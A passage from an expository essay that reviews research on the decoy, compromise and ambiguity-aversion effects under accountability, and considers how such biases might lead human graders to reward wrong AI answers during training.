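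The main study had 372 students at three universities. Accountable students printed their names on the questionnaire and initialed each page of choices. They read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by last name and that the class would evaluate those choices. They therefore knew about the evaluation before choosing (predecisional accountability), but could only guess their classmates' tastes. The other students left their names off the questionnaire.

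Each student saw one of three versions of each set, either the two original options alone or those two with one of the decoys. Besides the beers, students chose between two cars, one with a smoother ride and one with better fuel economy. The table gives the share of students who chose each option. An option's "own decoy" is the one it dominates.

| Option | Condition | No decoy | Own decoy added | Rival's decoy added |
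| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap beer | Confidential | 36% | 42% | 26% |
| Cheap beer | Accountable | 27% | 44% | 11% |
| Better beer | Confidential | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| Better beer | Accountable | 73% | 87% | 53% |
| Smoother car | Confidential | 33% | 59% | 29% |
| Smoother car | Accountable | 44% | 65% | 17% |
| Economical car | Confidential | 67% | 69% | 31% |
| Economical car | Accountable | 56% | 83% | 34% |

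In all eight rows, students chose the option more often with its own decoy than with no decoy, which violates regularity. Some differences were tiny, but the average gain was about 9 points among students whose choices were confidential and 20 among those held accountable.

Simonson compared the last two columns, which gives larger numbers because it combines the gain from an option's own decoy with the loss from its rival's. The average swing was about 24 points when choices were confidential and 41 when people were accountable for them, a difference of 17 points. The evidence for this difference is thin when each option is considered separately, because it was significant at the 5% level only for the better beer.

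To use all the data together, Simonson fitted a logit model, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses an option. Leaving out the decoy itself, the score for each option was

0.82 × utility + 1.17 × dominating + 0.44 × (dominating and accountable).

"Utility" estimates how much the student should like the option, calculated from the option's attributes and the importance ratings the student gave before choosing. "Dominating" is 1 if the option dominates another in the set and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only to accountable students.

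If a student would otherwise choose two options equally often, adding a decoy that one of them dominates multiplies that option's odds against the other by e^1.17, or about 3.2. The student then chooses it over the other about 76% of the time. For an accountable student, the multiplier is e^(1.17 + 0.44), or about 5, which raises the share to about 83%.

The coefficient of 0.44 has a standard error of 0.19, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.81. Accountability might have added almost nothing to the effect or more than doubled the odds. The model also treats all choices as independent, although each student made several, which can make the standard error too small.

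However, the students were under very little pressure. Accountable students rated how much they had expected to justify their choices to the class at an average of 4.20 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.19 for the others. The accountable students spent 25.7 minutes on the questionnaire, and the others spent 23.0. A grader whose supervisor reads every explanation has much more reason to worry, but the study does not show that the effect keeps growing with the pressure.

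A later hiring experiment, reported in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* (2006), found an even sharper difference. Individuals and groups chose among job candidates, and the decoy influenced their choices only when they knew they would have to justify their decision process. This counts against process accountability, which Patil and colleagues credit with more thorough searches for information. Other experiments have not consistently found that accountability strengthens the effect, so the increase is less certain than these two studies suggest.

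### The cheap beer

Accountability helped the better beer much more than the cheap one. When the better beer had its own decoy, 67% of students who chose confidentially and 87% of accountable students picked it. For the cheap beer with its own decoy, the shares were 42% and 44%. Simonson suggests that many accountable students expected their classmates to think more highly of someone who chose the higher-quality beer. Nobody had told them what the class would respect, but quality was a sensible guess.

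The decoy seems to have helped both beers about equally. It raised the cheap beer's share by 17 points among accountable students and 6 among confidential ones, compared with 14 and 3 points for the better beer. But without a decoy, only 27% of accountable students chose the cheap beer, compared with 36% of confidential ones, so the decoy's gain had to offset what seems to be embarrassment about choosing it. This reading depends on a 9-point gap between groups of about 60 students each, which could easily be chance.

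People therefore still make assumptions about an audience whose views they don't know. A grader who has never heard the reviewer's opinion of Answer A may still guess that reviewers respect work that looks careful. If Answer A looks careful, it would then have the same advantage as the better beer, even without a decoy. Simonson expected knowledge of an evaluator's preferences to affect choices more than dominance does, but that is a matter of conformity.

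### Do people really find the dominating option easier to defend?

To avoid a circular explanation, Simonson measured separately how defensible the options seemed. He had 100 psychology students rate how likely the marketing class was to criticize each possible choice and how hard each would be to justify.

An option might seem defensible because it has good attributes. To separate this from the decoy's influence, Simonson also showed the psychology students sets with one option removed and asked which of the remaining two a student worried about criticism would choose. After he controlled for these estimates, dominating a decoy still reduced the criticism that students expected (t = −5.03) and made the choice seem easier to justify (t = 3.15). The students were only predicting how the class would react, and the class might have reacted differently, but people who must justify a choice also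 act on such predictions.

Simonson then had a small group of graduate students think aloud while they chose from several sets, including beers, cars and supermarkets. The students chose the dominating option in 68 of the 82 decisions that included a decoy. In 27 of those 68, the student began by saying that one attribute was more important, so the decoy may not have affected the choice.

The other 41 decisions took more effort. Of these, 69% took more words than the median decision, compared with 29% of those that began with a clear priority. Only 39% agreed with the importance ratings the student had given beforehand, compared with 82%.

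One student had rated distance to a supermarket 10 out of 10 for importance and variety only 4. The student began by choosing the closest supermarket, then noticed that one of the two more distant stores beat the other on both counts, and switched to it:

| What the student noticed | What the student concluded |
| --- | --- |
| Store A is the closest, and distance is very important | Choose A |
| Store C has more variety than B and is half a mile closer | Choose C |

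Nothing in the second row compares C with A. The first row shows a considered preference, so the student didn't skip that comparison out of laziness. Simonson concluded that people use dominance to break a tie when weighing the attributes hasn't settled the choice, not to avoid the weighing. If so, telling people to think harder may not help. But difficult choices take longer anyway, so long deliberation doesn't prove that deliberating made the decoy more influential.

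### Does the effect occur outside tables of numbers?

Simonson described each option with a pair of numbers and conceded that people might not notice dominance as easily among realistic products. Frederick and colleagues argue that this limitation is severe. In several experiments, they presented the same options either entirely in numbers or with one attribute shown visually. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as a rating or as a photograph. The table shows how the decoy changed the share of people who chose the option it was meant to help.

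| Experiment | Numbers only | One attribute shown visually |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles, 507 people | 14% to 28% | 24% to 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | 21% to 37% | 34% to 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | 33% to 57% | 53% to 35% |

Across all the studies, the attraction effect appeared in four of the five tests that used only numbers, but in none of the 27 tests in which people could see or experience at least one attribute without a number attached. Sometimes the decoy seemed to make the option it resembled less popular. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53% chose grape. When the researchers added a watery grape as a decoy, only 39% chose the normal grape, though this drop fell just short of statistical significance.

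Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 product classes and got a reliable effect only 11 times.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that such failures should be expected when people already have strong preferences or can't easily see that one option dominates another. The Kool-Aid result fits the explanation about strong preferences better, because anyone can taste that a drink is watery, but people who dislike grape aren't undecided between the options. However, the reply narrows the claim, since an effect that requires near-indifference and obvious dominance won't occur in most shopping.

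Later tests support this narrower claim. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) committed to their methods in advance and varied how they displayed the options. They found a robust effect whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the attributes appeared as numbers or graphs, so the effect does not strictly require numbers. In a thesis, *Revisiting the decoy effect*, Xiao (2021) repeated two well-known experiments. One produced no effect, perhaps because its complicated design hid the relationship between the decoys and their targets, and the other produced a much smaller effect than the original. Xiao also found insufficient evidence for a proposed remedy, reminding people that they might regret their choice.

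The attraction effect may still occur when people must justify their choices, even if studies of ordinary choices fail to find it. Frederick and colleagues did not vary accountability, and in the hiring experiment the effect appeared only with accountability. But the failures to find it make it risky to apply the percentages from Simonson's beer and car experiments to anything else.

The attraction effect should be weaker for AI answers, because a grader judges the clarity of prose by reading it, much as a shopper judges a television by looking at it. A scoring rubric could bring the effect back, because giving each answer separate scores for explanation and accuracy, such as a 4 and a 3, turns the answers into a table of numbers.

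The only direct evidence on this point is mixed. Frederick and colleagues showed people photographs of television pictures. When people rated the picture quality before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. The decoy had no significant effect when they gave the ratings after choosing. In a similar experiment with gambles, estimating the probabilities first made no difference.

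### Ranking three AI answers

Developers sometimes have graders rank several answers to the same question. Applying the attraction effect to these rankings means extrapolating from choices among products and job candidates, but the direction of the predicted bias is clear.

In the disease-test example, Answer A wrongly concludes 90% and Answer B correctly says about 9%. A grader who has done the arithmetic already knows that Answer B is right, so adding a third answer should make little difference. A grader who hasn't done it has to weigh Answer A's better explanation against Answer B's conclusion, which may seem more believable, perhaps because the grader vaguely remembers that tests for rare diseases produce many false alarms.

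Now the grader gets a third answer, a sloppier copy of Answer A that also concludes 90% but has muddled steps and a missing definition. Answer A clearly beats this copy, but Answer B doesn't, because its two plain sentences explain less than even the muddled steps do. The grader can now tell a reviewer, "I put A first because it's the clearest of the worked solutions," and the reviewer can confirm that without knowing the right answer. If the third answer were instead a sloppier copy of Answer B that said "about 9%" in one garbled sentence, the grader could defend B as the clearer of the two short answers.

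| Third answer in the set | Answer it should help | Expected effect on false acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sloppier copy of Answer A | Answer A | Increase |
| Sloppier copy of Answer B | Answer B | Decrease |

Accountability should strengthen both effects if Simonson's result carries over. Someone who tested only the second kind of set could therefore conclude that accountability makes graders more accurate.

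In practice, the two kinds of set won't be equally common on a given question. If one model writes all the answers and falls for the 90% trap in seven attempts out of ten, a randomly drawn third answer will usually agree with Answer A. Even if the third answer is better presented than Answer A, a wrong answer still gains, because Answer A becomes the decoy for the third answer. The effect would then do the most damage on the questions the model usually gets wrong.

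Unlike a third beer, a third answer can be evidence of which option is right. Suppose a grader considers 90% and 9% equally likely to be right, then sees a separately produced answer of 90%. If such answers come out as 90% four times in five when that is correct and two times in five when it isn't, the odds double and the chance that 90% is right rises to 67%. A rewording of Answer A should leave it at 50%. Even separate answers that agree provide little evidence when many models make the same mistake. A grader who moves toward Answer A after seeing a second 90% is therefore not necessarily showing the attraction effect. To test for it, researchers would have to tell graders that the third answer is a copy.

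Language models also choose and judge, and the evidence on whether they show the attraction effect is mixed. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes research by Itzhak and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions showed the decoy effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) reported a preregistered test of a model that picks the correct label for a text. Adding a label similar to a wrong one lowered the wrong label's probability and raised the odds of the correct label against it by about 10%. The attraction effect would have made the wrong label more likely to be picked.

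That result is expected when similar options split their support, as two similar candidates do in an election. It may be weak evidence about dominance, because a similar label isn't necessarily a worse version of the original. But vote splitting could also affect human rankings, and it would complicate any measurement. If some graders rank the copy of Answer A first, Answer A's own share falls even if more graders than before accept 90%. Researchers should therefore count how often each conclusion wins as well as how often each answer does.

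The simplest protection is to show graders only Answers A and B. If a ranking is necessary, graders could record whether each conclusion is correct before they compare presentation. The reviewer could then ask specifically why A ranks above B, which graders can't answer by saying that A is clearer than the other 90% answer.

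## The compromise effect in choices that must be justified

In the compromise effect, adding a more extreme option makes its neighbor more popular by putting that neighbor in the middle. A decoy, by contrast, works because it is worse than one of the original options. Simonson showed the compromise effect with two calculator batteries. One lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery that was out of stock.

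| Out-of-stock battery | Chose 12 hours, 2% | Chose 14 hours, 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours, no corrosion | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% corrosion | 40% | 60% |

The majority switched from one battery to the other, although the two batteries on sale were the same in both rows.

In most of Simonson's other choice sets, students could also choose the extreme option. This makes the effect harder to produce, because a new product normally takes more customers from a similar product than from a dissimilar one. Adding a $146 television should have hurt the $299 model more than the $350 model, but it helped the $299 model at the expense of the $350 one.

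### Why the middle looks safe

Suppose a student has to justify a choice of battery to classmates and doesn't know whether they care more about battery life or corrosion. The three batteries are on a line at 0, 50 and 100, with the least corrosion at 0 and the longest life at 100. The classmates' ideal battery could be anywhere on the line. Picking either end could leave the student as much as 100 away from it, while picking the middle leaves the student at most 50 away. Simonson describes the middle as the choice with the smallest maximum error.

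This rule limits the worst case but doesn't always reduce the average disagreement. If half the classmates want 0 and the other half want 100, all three batteries are on average 50 away from what each classmate wants.

A middle option is harder to defend than one that beats a decoy, because it isn't the best at anything. If someone defends it as combining both attributes, a classmate can reply that it is strong in neither. Simonson still predicted that accountable people would choose the middle option more often, because it is safe even if nobody asks for reasons.

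### What accountability added

In the pilot study, the compromise effect was strong overall (t = 4.27) and significantly stronger among students who expected the class to evaluate their choices (t = 2.19).

The main study, in which accountable students expected the class to see their choices with their names attached, did not replicate this result. Across 11 options in five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Accountability increased that gain by an average of only 2.6 points. This small increase came from mouthwash, where the changes for the three options were +24, +15 and −5 points. The average change for the other eight options was slightly below zero.

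Simonson's logit model gives much the same result. The score for each option was

1.40 × utility + 0.63 × middle + 0.05 × (middle and accountable).

If a student would otherwise choose two options equally often, putting one of them in the middle raises its share against the other to about 65%, or about 66% if the student is accountable. The coefficient for that difference is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.11, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.17 to 0.27. At those limits, the middle option's share for an accountable student would be 61% or 71%. The data are therefore compatible with accountability weakening the effect a little, strengthening it moderately or not changing it.

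Simonson suggests that students at two of the three universities didn't take the threat of evaluation seriously enough. When the data from Simonson's own university were analyzed separately, the coefficient was significant (p < 0.01). Simonson may be right, but splitting the data after the main test has failed makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. The same threat also strengthened the attraction effect across the full sample, so it can't have been too weak to have any effect.

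Another explanation is that choosing the middle has a mixed reputation. The 100 psychology students who predicted the class's reactions expected less criticism of middle options (t = −4.0) but did not find them significantly easier to justify. When Simonson asked whom they would be more likely to criticize, 65 picked someone who tends to avoid the middle and 35 someone who tends to choose it. The students thought choosing the middle was safe and showed attention to both attributes, but they also called people who do it "wishy washy" and accused them of "settling for mediocrity."

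These ratings count against a common version of the theory, described in *Context Effects without Context* (2005), that a compromise might be the easiest option to justify when people are unsure which attribute is more important. Simonson's students thought a compromise was less likely to be criticized, but not that it was the easiest to justify. People therefore have a better reason to pick the middle option when they expect an audience to see only their choice than when they expect to be questioned about it.

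But people do give the middle position as a reason for their choice. When graduate students thought aloud, most of those who picked a middle option explained it with remarks like "I'll take the middle alternative." They had usually thought about the choice, since 71% of the decisions that ended in the middle took more words than the median decision, compared with 32% of the others.

### Giving reasons to a partner, or just giving reasons

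Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of purchase quantity on the compromise effect*, had 360 students choose orange juices that differed in attributes such as vitamin C and fiber. Some students wrote down their reasons and exchanged them with a partner. Among students buying one bottle, adding a third juice raised the middle juice's share relative to its original rival by 49 points when they exchanged reasons and by 28 points when they did not.

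About half of the apparent amplification, from 28 to 49 points, comes from the students who saw only two juices. Among them, 33% of those who had to give reasons chose the juice that was the middle option in the three-juice set, compared with 44% of those who didn't, so the effect was measured from a lower starting point. Cheng and colleagues did not test the increase directly. With about 45 students in each condition, a rough calculation puts it at one and a half standard errors, which is too little to rule out chance.

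Students who bought six bottles behaved differently, showing a compromise effect of 8 points without the exchange of reasons and −2 points with it. More than half of those choosing among three juices cited balance or a wish to avoid boredom as a reason for their purchases. They could compromise by buying a mix of brands, so they didn't need to buy six bottles of the middle one.

The direction of the effect can also depend on who is giving the reasons. Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, argue that people who must explain a decision choose among reasons rather than options. People with a strong need for uniqueness then choose unusual reasons, which lead them to unusual choices. Simonson and Nowlis found that having to explain a choice made the conventional option less attractive to these people in several kinds of decision,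 including whether to pick a compromise option.

This result does not directly contradict the prediction about accountability, because Simonson and Nowlis concluded that worry about being evaluated did not cause it. They identified evaluation by others as a limit on the effect, since it encourages conformity. People who write reasons without expecting anyone to judge them may express individual taste more than caution. A grader whose comments nobody reads may therefore choose differently from one whose reviewer reads every comment.

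### How reliable is the effect itself?

The evidence for the compromise effect itself is stronger than the evidence that accountability amplifies it. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, pooled 83 comparisons from 13 studies and found that people chose an option more often when it became the middle one. The effect did not differ significantly between students and other participants. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), which covered 142 experimental observations, also found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, though the strength of the effect varied a lot with experimental design.

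Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure the gain. Suppose 100 people split evenly between options B and C. After someone adds D, 30 choose B, 50 choose C and 20 choose D. C's absolute share is still 50%, but its relative share, counting only people who chose B or C, has risen from 50% to 62.5%. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations on three context effects and found that the compromise effect reliably raised relative shares but only weakly raised absolute ones. According to the 2016 analysis, different measures can lead to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens the effect. An experiment on accountability should therefore report both absolute and relative shares.

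The same analysis found that people avoided extremes more strongly when options had non-numerical attributes. This suggests that the compromise effect is more likely to influence judgments of prose than the attraction effect, which disappeared when Frederick and colleagues replaced some of the numbers with pictures. But *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) notes that simple changes to the layout of options on a screen can cancel or reverse such context effects, so graders might reach different verdicts if three answers are displayed side by side rather than stacked.

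Accountability may add little to the compromise effect if choosing the middle is largely automatic. UCLA Anderson Review describes a review by Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood that treats avoiding extremes as an ingrained habit. People with that habit would choose the middle even when their choices were confidential. *Not Just for Consumers* reports experiments that produced the compromise effect in simple perceptual decisions, where people have no tastes to defend. Those decisions are about facts, as grading is, so the result is also some reason to expect the effect in grading.

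### Answers of 9%, 50% and 90%

In the disease-test example, suppose a third answer, C, says that tests can be wrong in both directions, so a positive result means about a 50% chance of having the disease. To the grader, who can't do the arithmetic, Answer A's 90% and Answer B's 9% each seem 45% likely to be right, and C's 50% seems only 10% likely.

| Answer accepted | Grader's estimate that it is right | Largest possible distance from the right answer |
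| --- | --- | --- |
| B: 9% | 45% | 81 points |
| C: 50% | 10% | 41 points |
| A: 90% | 45% | 81 points |

Under the rule of smallest maximum error, the grader should accept Answer C, even though by the grader's own estimate it is the least likely to be correct. The rule would make sense if the reviewer cared about distance, as classmates with unknown tastes might, because a compromise between two tastes can be a good choice for everyone. But the grader has to decide which answer is correct, and a number halfway between a right answer and a wrong one is also wrong.

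Accepting Answer C is safe only if the reviewer doesn't know the answer either and might think 50% sounds reasonable. A reviewer with an answer key would mark 50% wrong, just like 90%, so outcome accountability with right-or-wrong scoring removes the advantage of choosing the middle answer.

Whether the bias helps or hurts depends on which wrong answers are in the set. If Answer C instead said 1%, because the model ignored the test result and repeated how common the disease is, the three answers would be 1%, 9% and 90%, with the right answer in the middle. A company that tested graders on sets like this could think they were skilled when they were only picking the middle answer out of caution.

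Comparing more answers might weaken the preference for middle ones. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because an extreme option looks less extreme when others are close to it. An answer of 9% may be easier to accept beside answers of 8% and 10%, but a wrong answer of 90% may also be easier to accept when several answers make the same mistake.

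### Ties and middling scores

Graders can also choose the middle of a rating scale. A grader comparing Answers A and B can call them about equal, and one scoring them from 1 to 7 can give both a 4. These verdicts limit how wrong the grader can look, and they are most tempting when there are reasons on both sides. But Tetlock and Boettger's participants made more extreme predictions when the facts all supported the same conclusion, so accountable people don't choose the midpoint regardless of the evidence.

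A tie seems harmless because it doesn't favor the wrong answer, but it can erase much of the right answer's advantage. Reward models commonly convert the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a grader prefers one of them:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A)).

Suppose ten graders compare the answers, and the developer counts a tie as half a vote for each answer. Six graders know that Answer B is right and vote for it, while four can't tell and record ties. Answer B gets 8 votes out of 10, for a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Now suppose three of the six worry about having to defend "about 9%" and record ties too. Answer B gets 6.5 votes and the gap shrinks to about 0.62, although nobody has voted for Answer A.

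Some developers might discard ties instead. If every grader falls back on a tie, the reward model learns nothing from this pair. It has to score the two answers from what it learned on other pairs, and if clear layout often went with correct answers in those pairs, it may score Answer A higher.

A middling score can directly reward a wrong answer. Many training methods compare each of a model's attempts at a question with the average of its attempts at that question, and make the above-average ones more likely in future. Suppose Answer A gets a 4, two sloppier answers of 90% get 2 each, and an admission that the model isn't sure also gets a 2. The average is 2.5, so the training favors Answer A, which is confident and wrong, over the honest admission of doubt, even though the grader meant the 4 as "I don't know."

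However, retreating to the midpoint doesn't necessarily favor the most polished answer. A grader who would have given Answer A a 6 for its presentation might cautiously give it a 4, which reduces the reward for polish. The same caution could raise a badly written wrong answer from 2 to 4 and lower the score of a right answer that deserved a 7.

Separate scores for clarity and accuracy could put polished answers at a disadvantage in another way. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, found that people also see an option as more extreme when its own attribute values differ more from each other. An answer that scores 3 for clarity and 3 for accuracy may therefore look like a safer choice than one that scores 5 for clarity and 2 for accuracy. If both answers are wrong, the grader could falsely accept the less polished one.

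Removing the option of a tie would force graders to pick an answer, but those who can't do the arithmetic might then choose based on layout. Since 9% and 90% can't both be right, a tie on correctness is accurate only when both answers are wrong. A better form would ask whether each conclusion is right, wrong or beyond the grader's ability to check. The developer could then send the unchecked answers to someone who knows how to combine a base rate with a test result, instead of recording the grader's uncertainty as a 4.

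## Ambiguity aversion in choices that others observe

A grader who can't check an answer doesn't know how likely it is to be right. Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity." Many people avoid ambiguity, choosing a bet with known odds over one with unknown odds. Some experiments suggest that they avoid it more when other people can see how the bet turns out.

The classic example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes a version with two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The other contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You choose a color, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if it matches. People typically don't care which color they bet on, but with either color they would rather draw from the urn whose proportions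 they know.

No single probability fits these choices. Let r be the probability a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. If they prefer the known urn for a bet on red, r is less than 1/2. If they also prefer it for a bet on black, 1 − r is less than 1/2, so r is greater than 1/2. Someone who suspects that only 40% of the balls in the unknown urn are red should prefer that urn for a bet on black, because they would expect to win 60% of the time.

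Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people behave this way deliberately, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, Camerer and Weber's (1992) review of the early experiments, reports that people give up around 10% to 20% of a bet's expected value to avoid ambiguity. For a bet with an even chance of winning $100, that is $5 to $10.

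### Choosing an urn in front of other people

*Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986) reports five experiments that tested six explanations for why people avoid ambiguity. Only the expectation that others would evaluate the decision affected what people chose. The explanation is that people then pick the option that seems easiest to justify, which here is the one with known odds. The table lists five of the explanations with the results that Camerer and Weber describe. The sixth was that people don't avoid ambiguity deliberately.

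| Possible reason for avoiding the unknown urn | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Someone may have rigged it | People who said it couldn't be biased against them still avoided it |
| People don't care, but have to pick one | Many still avoided it when they could say they were indifferent |
| People dislike risk in general | Attitudes to risk and to ambiguity did not correlate |
| People fear regret when they learn what was in the urn | Aversion was no stronger when they expected to see the contents afterward |
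| Others will evaluate the choice | Aversion was stronger when others would watch |

In the experiment with onlookers, people chose between versions of the two urns and rated the strength of their preference on a seven-point scale. Those who knew that other participants would watch the gamble they chose and see what the urn contained were significantly more ambiguity averse. The onlookers seem to have caused the difference, since revealing the contents had no effect by itself. But Camerer and Weber called the effect of onlookers weak and wanted to see it replicated.

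An audience might matter because it assigns credit and blame unevenly. Camerer and Weber connect the result to Heath and Tversky's conjecture that people who know what they are doing can take credit for winning, while people who don't can only take the blame for losing. A loss with the 50–50 urn is bad luck, but if you lose with the unknown urn, someone can ask why you bet on something you knew so little about.

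### Hiding which prize a person wants

Experiments that add onlookers show that an audience can strengthen ambiguity aversion, but they don't show how much aversion would remain without one. Even a participant alone with the experimenter has an audience, because the experimenter knows whether the participant won. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker solved this problem in *Causes of ambiguity aversion* (2008) by using prizes whose value only the participant knew.

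In a first, simpler test on paper, 41 students imagined choosing between a bag with 20 red and 20 green chips, which paid €15 for a correct bet on the color, and a bag with an unknown mixture, which paid €16. Nineteen of the students first wrote down their names and email addresses, because a researcher might contact them to ask for an explanation. Of these, 15 (79%) chose the known bag, compared with 11 of the 22 students (50%) who gave no personal details. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided p-value would be just above that threshold.

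In the main experiment, 140 students came in one at a time, and each won one of two films on DVD, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me if You Can*. Trautmann and colleagues chose this pair because most of the 50 students in an earlier survey strongly preferred one film to the other, but an observer would have had trouble guessing which. The procedure had four steps:

1. The student decided which film they wanted. Some wrote it down in front of the experimenter, and the others kept it to themselves.
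2. The student put a sticker with a cross on one DVD and a sticker with a circle on the other, in whichever order they liked.
3. The student drew a card from one of two stacks. Every card listed the numbers 1 to 6 with a cross or a circle beside each. Cards in the "50–50" stack had exactly three crosses, while cards in the "?" stack could have any number from zero to six.
4. The student rolled a die. The symbol beside that number on the card decided which DVD they took home.

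When the preference was private, the experimenter could watch the whole procedure and still not know whether the student had won or lost.

For some students, both kinds of card cost the same. Others received €10 and had to buy their card, and a "?" card was 50 cents cheaper. The table shows the share of students who chose the 50–50 stack.

| Student's preferred film | Same price | "?" card 50 cents cheaper |
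| --- | --- | --- |
| Known to the experimenter | 65% | 43% |
| Private | 33% | 17% |

Keeping the preference private reduced the share choosing known odds by about 31 percentage points, while the discount reduced it by about 20. The discount also helps rule out that students didn't care which stack they used, because anyone indifferent should take the cheaper card. Yet 43% of students whose preference was known paid the extra 50 cents for known odds. That is a fair amount, since students on average valued their preferred film at only €2.19 more than the other.

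The experimenter could see which stack a student chose in both conditions, but could see whether the student lost in only one. If students had avoided the "?" stack only because choosing it looked odd, they should have avoided it in both conditions.

With equal prices and private preferences, two thirds of the students chose the "?" stack, significantly more than half. Trautmann and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen it out of curiosity about the card. If so, the claim that ambiguity aversion disappeared is a bit too strong. Some students may still have disliked the unknown odds while a larger number were curious, and the percentages can't separate the two effects.

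Students' reports afterward also fit the idea that losing an ambiguous bet is embarrassing. Among those who kept their preference private, drew a "?" card and preferred one film to the other, 26 of 40 said they had won the film they wanted, when chance would give about 20. Some may have been saving face or talked themselves into liking what they got. Of those who drew a 50–50 card, 8 of 14 said they had won, but this group is too small for a useful comparison.

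A third experiment measured how much people worry about what others think of them. Sixty-three participants chose between the two kinds of urn for a chance at €15, knowing that the experimenter would read their choices aloud and play the bets in front of a small group. Overall, 73% chose the known urn. Asked hypothetically, the more worried half said they would pay €2.91 more for the known bet than for the unknown one, while the less worried half would pay €1.28 more. In the real choices, 78% of the more worried half and 68% of the less worried half chose the known urn, a much smaller difference that could easily be due to chance.

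### A replication that supports three explanations

Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, reported a preregistered replication, planned with Gilad Feldman, with 804 American participants after exclusions. Only the test of the first of the five original experiments was a close replication. It found ambiguity aversion again, though the effect was modest (a Cramér's V of 0.18, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). It also found that people who avoided risk tended to avoid ambiguity (a correlation of 0.38), whereas Curley and colleagues had found no such link.

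The tests of the second and fourth experiments were conceptual replications, which examine the same ideas by different methods. Yiu found support for evaluation by others as a reason for ambiguity aversion. The two averages were 1.41 standard deviations apart (d = 1.41), which is very large for a psychology experiment. However, anticipated regret had an almost identical effect (d = 1.43), and the suspicion that the unknown option is biased against the player also had a large effect on a different measure (h = 2.66). Curley and colleagues had rejected both regret and suspicion as explanations.

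The effect size of 1.41 most likely compares ratings of how justifiable a choice would be to others. It probably doesn't measure how onlookers affect people's choices. Participants gave ratings like these on a scale from 0 to 6, according to the *Reply to decision letter #175* at Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviewed the study plan before data collection.

Ratings of justifiability are still useful because they measure it separately from choice. They support the claim that choosing known odds is easier to defend, but they can't show that people avoid unknown odds more often when they expect to defend their choice.

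The result for bias against the player has a different problem. Participants read that the mixture in the unknown bag was likely to be biased against them. One reviewer, Hayley Jach, objected that this gave them information about the odds. If participants believed it, they had a good reason to choose the other bag, whether or not they disliked ambiguity.

### Aversion when nobody is watching

People also avoid ambiguity in online experiments, where no one is in the room. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, gave 708 Americans a gamble in which unknown odds could only help. The participant draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn and wins $3 if the colors match. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of a match is

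p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

The squared term can't be negative, so the chance of winning is never below 50%. It is exactly 50% with equal numbers of red and blue balls, and 52% with 60 of one color and 40 of the other. A rigged urn would therefore favor the player. Even so, about half of the participants preferred the known urn (the abstract gives 55% and the introduction 45%), and participants were willing to pay 8.5% more for it.

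Some of them may have misunderstood the gamble, although Jabarian and Lazarus tested for this and concluded that confusion was not the main cause. The experiment shows that ambiguity aversion doesn't require a visible audience, but participants may still have imagined one. The researchers would know who won, and Trautmann and colleagues argue that even a hypothetical choice can make people picture themselves losing in front of others.

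In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) offers another explanation, that people are wary of betting against someone who knows more than they do. In the usual experiment, the researcher may know what is in the urn whose contents are hidden from participants. When other participants filled that urn instead, Chen found that people preferred the ambiguous bet. Related studies that Chen cites had mixed results. In one, aversion was absent when fellow participants filled the urn, but in another, most people remained averse when balls bouncing through an irregular board determined its contents.

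Chen also criticizes the DVD experiment because telling students to keep their preferred film secret may have made the experimenter seem like an opponent. That might have changed how they thought about the game, but it should have made them more suspicious of the "?" stack, and they chose it more often instead.

*Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a review of the experimental work, describes the evidence on psychological mechanisms as mixed. An audience probably increases ambiguity aversion in some settings, especially when it can see a failure, but is unlikely to be the only cause.

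### Exact answers and hedged answers

None of these people were grading AI answers. To apply the results to the disease-test example, suppose Answer B now gives "about 9%, though it would be higher for someone with symptoms." The qualification is correct, because the disease is more common among people with symptoms than in the general population. Answer A still gives 90% without qualification. To a grader who can't do the arithmetic, choosing Answer A may feel like choosing the urn with 50 red balls, and choosing Answer B like choosing the urn with unknown contents.

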